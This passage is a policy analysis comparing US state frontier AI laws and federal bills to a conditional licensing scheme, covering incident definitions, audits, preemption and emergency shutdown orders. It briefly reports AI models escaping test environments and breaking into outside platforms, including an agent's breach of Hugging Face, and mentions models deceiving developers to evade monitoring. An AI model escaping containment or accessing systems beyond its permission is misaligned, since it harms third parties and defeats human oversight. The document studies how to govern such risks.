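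Researchers could test whether fear of sanctions drives the repairs by following each deadline through successive editions of the EPA's table, such as *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2025), and recording when the state filed its repair. If it does, filings should cluster shortly before the sanction date. They should cluster less in states whose air is clean everywhere, because the offset and highway sanctions don't apply to them. Comparing the two groups on the same federal requirement would be especially informative.

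Even with filing dates, a threat could appear successful only because the EPA accepted a poor repair to avoid imposing a sanction. To rule this out, independent reviewers would have to grade a sample of repairs without knowing which ones were submitted under threat of a sanction. The EPA's internal records of problems that staff noticed but never turned into formal findings would be even more valuable, because those cases appear in none of the public counts.

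### Too few developers for statistics

The air program covers more than 12,000 plants, while frontier AI has fewer than a dozen developers. Nobody will be able to run a study like Sigman's on AI licenses. Suppose eight developers each need three licenses a year, half from a strong state office and half from a weak one. A licensed model has a 5 percent chance of a serious incident if the strong office reviewed it and a 10 percent chance if the weak one did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about this many licenses from each office:

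(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

Each office would issue 12 licenses a year, so the study would take 36 years. During that time, the weak office would be doubling the danger, but no one could prove it from incident counts. Catastrophes would be far rarer than 5 percent, so a study of them would take even longer.

But direct checking is much easier with so few licenses. State air agencies renew about 3,000 permits a year, and the EPA can't read them all closely. A federal AI office could repeat the most important safety tests for all 24 licenses in the example and compare its results with the state's. If a state office missed a dangerous ability in two of its 12 models, federal officials would know within a year, before any incident occurred.

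## State frontier AI laws in operation

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, require officials to collect safety documents from developers but not to run safety tests, so a federal office may have no state tests to repeat. These laws are still the most direct evidence on whether a state could run a licensing program, because they already require state offices to deal with the companies that would need licenses.

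### Three laws in nine months

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. She signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6.

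All three laws use the 10^26-operation threshold and place most duties on "large frontier developers," those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are also worded almost identically. Each covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

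Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes New York's quick alignment with California as an example of the "Sacramento Effect," while R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which considers such mandates misguided, describes their spread as contagion. The copying extended to specific programs. An earlier Illinois bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), proposed a public computing project called ILCompute four months after California had authorized planning for CalCompute.

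Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the Illinois law adds to one, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in February that New York had avoided one by harmonizing with California. Carnegie's view seems more accurate for frontier models. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, fees and audits, and a developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will usually satisfy all three states.

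| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration and fees January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| **Office** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| **Incident report due** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
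| **Registration** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Fee** | None | Share of the office's costs | Share of the agency's costs |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **First official incident summary** | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

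In the mortgage and insurance laws, Congress got states to act by threatening to displace them. These three states acted without a federal deadline, so Congress may not need a threat to get the states that matter most to pass an AI law. It would still need a way to make them run the program well.

### What developers must do

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with the reasons for the change.

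When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The state laws let it publish both on the day of the release, so officials may have no chance to read the summary before customers start using the model.

Officials get some information earlier. Large developers must send them confidential summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally, normally every three months. California lets developers choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.

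The developer largely writes the standard it must meet. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives expert help with a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards." If both release models that give such help, only the first has clearly broken the law. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring frameworks to explain things "in detail," but a detailed framework can still commit a company to very little.

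In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Both arguments are reasonable for a disclosure law, but a licensing office couldn't rely on them because it would need its own standard for deciding which models pass.

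Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large ones. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model before earning $500 million a year, and these clauses would not let a state fine it for failing to report an incident.

### Which incidents count

Under all three laws, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same is true when somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. Outside testing, they must report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

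A model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers would often meet none of these criteria if nobody was hurt. By November 2026, models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of recent incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to consider expanding the definition to cover cases like it (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)).

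New York and Illinois copied this flawed definition, which was out of date before developers had to file any reports under New York's law. The later laws improved on California's in one respect. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* points out that SB 53 starts its 15-day period when a developer "discovers" an incident but doesn't define the word. New York and Illinois start theirs when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company can't easily gain time by prolonging its investigation.

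Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It doesn't have to review the definition of critical safety incidents.

### How near the laws come to a license

New York and Illinois come closest to licensing frontier AI. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has almost the same sentence, which resembles a licensing rule when read alone.

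But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The duty amounts to registration because the developer doesn't have to pass a safety test, and neither law gives officials grounds to refuse a complete statement or the power to revoke it.

The penalty for ignoring the ban is also mild. After a hearing, either state can charge a developer $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year in penalties, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a missing statement is a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Neither law lets the office order a developer to take a model offline.

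These provisions give a state some of what a licensing office would need: a list of developers, emergency contacts and an income that doesn't depend on the legislature's yearly budget. Illinois can also add an earlier year's deficit to the next year's fees, which helps a small office that loses one of its few paying developers. New York's office can write further reporting rules, including one that requires developers to submit their frameworks directly.

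New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Other states can claim jurisdiction over the same model on the same basis. This overlap causes little trouble for disclosure, because a company can send much the same document to each state. But if each state could refuse a license, the strictest one would decide whether the model reached customers in all of them. The states could avoid this by recognizing each other's licenses, but the current laws have no rule for choosing the home state that would issue the license.

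Of the state laws, California's SB 53 is the furthest from a licensing system. It requires no registration, fee or audit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement. New York also dropped audits from its bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

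Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make the fee depend on the result, and it must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

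The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and must also assess the developer's internal controls. It doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a developer that followed a weak framework could pass.

The law doesn't make clear how much of an audit report state officials will see. Officials can request the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. A licensing law would have to settle what officials can see, because they can't reasonably approve a model if the developer can withhold the most important test results.

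### When a federal rule counts as compliance

Each law lets developers satisfy at least some of its requirements by following a federal standard. A state office judges whether the federal standard is good enough and withdraws its acceptance if the standard becomes too weak, which reverses the usual conditional scheme.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Once a developer tells the office that it wants to use the federal rule, it can satisfy the state's reporting duty by meeting that rule, and it violates state law if it doesn't. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying.

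New York's clause works the same way, except that developers must send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to federal authorities, so New York still receives the information even when it gives up its own reporting rule. In both states the clause covers only incident reports, so developers must still publish their frameworks.

Illinois lets a federal standard replace its whole law, but only if that standard also requires equivalent catastrophic risk management and independent audits. Under the statute, the agency "shall" designate at least one qualifying federal standard, but with no federal AI law in force, there may be none to designate.

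Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 48 hours but didn't require audits. California and New York could accept the federal rule, but Illinois couldn't. If a later administration extended the deadline to 30 days, New York would have to revoke its acceptance, and California probably would too. Developers would return to the state deadlines at once, because the state laws would have stayed in force. This kind of backstop is already operating, whereas a federal takeover needs new staff and procedures.

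The states can accept federal guidance as well as law, so a voluntary federal standard could become binding on any developer that chose to rely on it. But developers will presumably choose the federal rule only when it is easier to follow. The state office also has no deadline for noticing that a federal rule has weakened, much as the EPA has no deadline for finding that a state's air program has failed.

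A rival bill in Illinois would have deferred much further. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer could have complied by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, and would then have been protected from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. An agreement between one company and one agency could thus have replaced the state's rules. SB 53 has a narrower exception and doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

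### The record so far

Only California has almost a year of experience with its law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no record yet. Illinois won't require developers to have frameworks or audits until 2028.

After California's SB 53 took effect, Mondaq reported that the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was directing developers to contact details on its website. This is a much smaller failure than the EPA's delays with air permits, but a licensing office would need a working system on the first day.

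The public has no complete record of what developers have reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests, and California doesn't have to give its legislature a summary of incidents, which must be anonymous and aggregated, until January 2027. If the summary shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing went wrong, developers didn't report what did, or the law's narrow definition of an incident excluded it.

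Enforcement should be easier to follow, because only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only through a civil suit. A court case could also show how much detail a framework needs, which the statute leaves fairly open. Outsiders can help by checking a company's conduct against its published framework, but they can't see the confidential reports.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum staff or a separate budget for the Office of Emergency Services. An AI licensing statute should require at least the staffing and cost estimates that the EPA requires for air permits, because a state can easily copy another state's definitions but still needs its own engineers.

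Hiring may be hard for the state because it recruits from the same small group as the companies it oversees. Michael Chen, a member of the *Trust but Verify* writing group, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and another member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the group and proposed the private-certifier plan, is now at OpenAI. These three cases are only weak evidence about the wider labor market.

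State officials can receive documents, check that a company filed them, and ask a court to fine it if it didn't. But SB 53 has never required them to examine a model and decide whether people should be allowed to use it, so this record doesn't show whether they can judge a model's safety.

### California's next step

California may soon require more. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. On September 18 he ordered agencies to implement both laws faster and gave a group of experts two months to suggest further changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

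One question in the order was whether verification organizations should work in developers' offices and regularly test an emergency shutdown switch. An evaluator on site could see how a company uses a model before releasing it, whereas the quarterly summaries give only the company's own account. The evaluator could also become too friendly with the staff it works beside every day.

The recommendations came out on November 18, as scheduled. They would let the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

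Together these powers would correct the main weakness of SB 53, which is that companies write their own standard. They would also bring California close to licensing. If models that failed their tests couldn't be released, verification would in effect be a license. The announcement didn't propose such a ban, and the powers themselves are only proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

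The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. California can evidently get good advice for two months, but a licensing office would need people who can review models every week for years. The state would probably have to rely on private verifiers for much of that work.

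CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. If the consensus extends only to publishing frameworks, Congress would still have to persuade states to take on the much harder job of licensing.

### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS notes. Besides the broadband condition and the lawsuits, the White House has worked against individual bills, even in states its own party controls. In February 2026 it opposed Utah's HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The sponsor was Doug Fiefia, the Republican who later objected to a three-year bar on state rules. Utah still had no frontier AI law in July, when Illinois became the third state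 with one.

Democratic governors have cited federal inaction as a reason to go ahead with state laws. When Illinois enacted SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker contrasted working together on safeguards with letting a few companies escape accountability, and said that "Illinois has chosen our path," according to the Daily Herald. In his September announcement, Newsom complained that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

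The pressure seems to have worked better on Republican legislators, such as those in Louisiana, who have more to lose by defying a Republican president. That makes it hard to tell how many states would join a licensing program if Washington encouraged them to. It also creates a problem for the states most likely to apply first, California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Under a conditional license passed before 2029, a federal agency answering to President Trump would decide whether their programs were good enough.

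## Federal AI bills compared with a conditional license

No federal AI bill or draft public as of early December 2026 would have a federal agency approve state licensing programs. The proposals contain much of what a conditional license needs, including federal safety standards, fees and emergency orders, but they give states a much smaller role than issuing licenses.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

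The earliest proposals would only have blocked state AI laws. The Trump administration failed twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left preemption out of the annual defense bill. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," Broadband Breakfast reported.

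On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a trade in their draft Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed assessors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that these federal duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to renegotiate the trade.

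The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the draft "cooperative federalism" and compares it to the Clean Air Act and a children's online privacy law. Like the draft, the privacy law lets state attorneys general sue, so that comparison is fair. The Clean Air Act is a poor comparison because under it a state writes permits, collects fees and can lose its program, while the draft would only let a state read companies' reports and sue the companies.

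Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. Its bar on state laws is narrower but has no end date. The bar covers catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate companies that only use AI. But one of the barred subjects expressly includes any requirement that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model, so the bill would make a state licensing program illegal.

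The wording leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers state laws already in force. A state could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations," but a court might read "new" as exempting duties that existed before the act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace them.

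Trahan's November 19 rewrite would preempt only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Obernolte had not signed on by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Under a federal floor, someone must decide which state laws are "more protective," a problem Broadband Breakfast raised in November. Suppose a state requires audits every three months but keeps the results secret, while federal law requires yearly audits and publishes the results. Neither law is plainly stricter, and courts would probably have to decide after the state had begun enforcing its law.

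### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July bill divides companies into three tiers. A company enters the lowest tier when it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The other two tiers depend on money, counted across the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
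| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and fee, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A company moves to a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. A lab that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned less than $50 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to be audited. The state laws have a similar but wider gap because they start at $500 million in yearly revenue.

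The bill's definition of an incident is better than the states'. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, or any theft of its weights, even if the incident injured nobody.

The bill would make large developers register and pay a fee before they work on frontier models, as New York and Illinois do. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times the states' rate.

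The bill creates a true licensing system only for the assessors (IVOs). An applicant must submit a plan describing its testing methods and its staff's qualifications. To grant a license, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the IVO seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or uses methods that new technology has made obsolete.

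A conditional scheme would treat a state office in much the same way. The rule on obsolete methods would be especially useful for state offices, because a state could carefully run outdated tests and miss a new danger. But the bill has no equivalent of a federal takeover. If a developer's IVO lost its license, the developer would have to find another, and no federal team would do the work in the meantime.

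An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether it was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This schedule isn't tied to model releases, so a developer could launch a model a week after one report and sell it for almost six months before the next. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and an IVO would have to file a supplement within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer held, but neither step would have to come before the launch.

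The standard is also too loose for a license. An IVO would ask whether a developer's precautions keep its models' expected benefits above their catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage is $10 billion, so it would pass easily. A licensing office would need some limit on the risk itself.

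It's also unclear what happens to a developer that ignores its assessor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raised this problem with the June draft. The July bill partly fixes it, because the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. But the penalty clause for very large developers applies to a company that fails to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, and doesn't mention one that responds but makes no changes.

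State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and IVO reports, and could sue for the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. If the US attorney general sued first, the states could not sue over the same violation. If the US attorney general sued after they did, their case would pause. State enforcement would therefore be a good backstop if the Justice Department did nothing, but a poor one if it filed a weak suit and let it drag on.

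The emergency orders come closest to direct control over a model. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, 2028. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and if it waits until that day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14. The model could be off the market for four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding.

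Until a final order is issued, a court could hear only constitutional claims. Anthropic's shutdown in June lasted 18 days, so a similar one under this bill could begin and end without ordinary judicial review. But the bill would also give developers some protection from improvised orders, because its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still try to justify an export order on other grounds, such as foreign access.

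A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade the order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

### The rival proposals

On the day Trahan announced her rewrite, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a floor. Support for a floor extends beyond Democrats to one of the sponsors, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who wants her state to be able to set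 its own safeguards. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring.

Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Only Commerce could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation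 and incident reporting.

A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders, and the procedure would probably fare better than the FRONTIER Act's if courts decided that models are speech. But the government would have to prove the danger while customers kept using the model. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this design after what happened to it in June.

Senate negotiators are considering a broader power to block models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. This power is a veto rather than a license because a developer could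 release a model if officials did nothing. When the terms leaked in September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced in July, deals only with shutdowns. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

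Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If regulators applied that revenue threshold to each model separately, a new model would be exempt when it first came out, which is when officials know least about it.

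The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers to put their models through Energy Department tests before release, but the models would not have to pass. The department would therefore learn about dangerous models without being able to block their release. The permanent system it would later propose could include an approval requirement.

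The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar framework in which federal testing is mandatory but the testers cannot block a release. A developer could also go ahead if the testers missed their deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the testing office's staff. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. Having so few labs also makes state testing offices harder to justify, because several offices would compete for experts to review the same companies.

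Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to a true license. She released it on October 1 as a framework, not a bill, and modeled it on the supervision of national banks. Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

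A charter would last ten years, which is a very long time in AI, though the separate approval of each high-risk system would partly make up for that. The role of Congress seems a worse flaw. Every frontier developer is worth far more than $1 billion, so Congress, which has yet to pass a law regulating frontier AI, would have to vote on each one. Senators could hold up a charter for reasons unrelated to safety. The framework would also separate AI companies from cloud and chip businesses and put union representatives on their boards. These measures go well beyond safety and would greatly narrow the framework's support.

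Other proposals involve even less licensing. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would impose a duty of care on AI developers, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Crowell & Moring expects Rep. Ro Khanna to propose banning models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

### What the bills leave out

The table compares the main proposals. "Not announced" marks points that the negotiators or sponsors have yet to make public.

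| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | States' role | Temporary orders | Sanctions on developers | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, July** | Working as an IVO; large developers only register | Commerce Department | Attorneys general can opt in and sue | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Bars new state duties in three areas; floor in the November rewrite |
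| **SAFE AI Act outline** | Not announced | Federal government | May adopt stronger rules | Yes; length not announced | Civil penalties | Floor |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Nothing; evaluators register | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | No licensing role | Court-ordered halt | Not announced | Overrides some state laws |
| **Senate draft** | Nothing, but officials can block a release | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Overrides state AI laws |
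| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Nothing | Homeland Security Department | No licensing role | Slowdown or shutdown | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | Not its subject |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** | Release, without first joining federal testing | Energy Department runs the tests | No licensing role | None | Daily fines | None |
| **National AI Charter Act** | Operating an AI company; releasing high-risk systems | Congress or a new federal authority | Stricter rules; attorneys general enforce and advise | Inspectors can order a shutdown | Civil penalties and separation orders | Floor |

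Sanctions on developers are the most fully worked-out part of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act alone has daily fines, injunctions, emergency orders and prison terms. None of the proposals gives a state a program to run, so none includes sanctions on states, interim approval, deficiency notices or federal takeover.

A federal floor is the approach most compatible with a conditional license because it lets states keep stricter laws, possibly including licensing laws. But none of the proposals so far would determine which state reviews a model or require other states to accept the result. Congress would have to add both rules and a federal agency to judge the state offices.

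The July bill also lacks funding comparable to the June draft's. That draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose current appropriation is $15 million. The July bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, and it provides no money for state offices.

### Positions and replies

State legislators feared that companies would use a federal freeze to challenge state laws in court. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trahan's office replied that the draft would not affect state laws on how people deploy and use AI. Bullock doubted that courts would separate those laws so clearly from laws on development. If a company could comply with a child-safety rule for chatbots only by retraining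 its model, a judge might well treat the rule as regulating development. The July bill's list of barred subjects addresses much of this objection, and a floor would address more of it.

The industry's main argument is that 50 sets of rules are expensive. A trade association economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, and legislatures enacted 131 of those in 2025. Only three states have frontier laws, which are nearly identical, so preempting only those laws would save far less.

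The three leading AI companies also want a federal law, and all had published blueprints for one by the time the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) released *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A predictable procedure would help them, since the government followed none when it restricted Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI argues that companies shouldn't write their own standards, because each of the three has weakened or worked around its earlier safety commitments. That is a good reason for an outside standard, but it doesn't settle whether federal or state officials should apply it.

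Labor unions were among the critics of the June draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Policy analysts had warned in April that a federal ceiling would weaken state protections for workers. Trahan's office answered that general labor and workplace laws would survive. That reply covers existing rules on pay and safety better than future state laws written specifically for AI. A license limited to catastrophic risk would not affect such laws, but would do little for workers who fear losing their jobs. Jayapal's framework offers unions more, including board seats and collective bargaining.

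Safety groups are divided on the FRONTIER Act. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill to date. ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately, while the market for assessors would take years to develop.

The bill's deadlines support ARI's argument. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the rules for IVOs would be due on August 28. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO six months later, very large developers would have until the end of February 2029 to hire one. By then, the bill would have blocked state audit rules for two years, including the Illinois rule requiring audits from January 2028. The yearly federal compliance audits would begin in March 2028, but they would check only whether a company followed its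 own framework. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until IVOs were operating.

ARI would allow preemption only after Congress had enacted a strong federal framework, and only within the narrow area that framework covered. This reverses the usual conditional scheme, because the federal government would have to meet a condition before it could displace state law. ARI would also have the government test models at first and gradually hand testing over to private assessors.

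Bullock makes the best case against giving states the main role. Serious regulation of frontier AI may soon become necessary, expertise takes years to build, and the federal government already has far more of it. In Illinois, auditors will work for the companies they audit, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write rules for the auditors, so companies may look for the least demanding one. A conditional license would partly address these concerns, since the federal agency would write the standard and check the states' work. But it would also spread scarce engineers across more offices, and state licensing would have to be good enough to justify that.

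The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That is a sound reason for Congress to set the standard, but states could still help apply it. Air pollution also crosses state lines, and Congress lets states issue the permits. The administration's view of licensing has also shifted. Bullock notes that before the June orders, senior officials had considered a mandatory system like drug approval.

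### Before the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and by mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu wants the House to pass his shutdown bill before then, and in January he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

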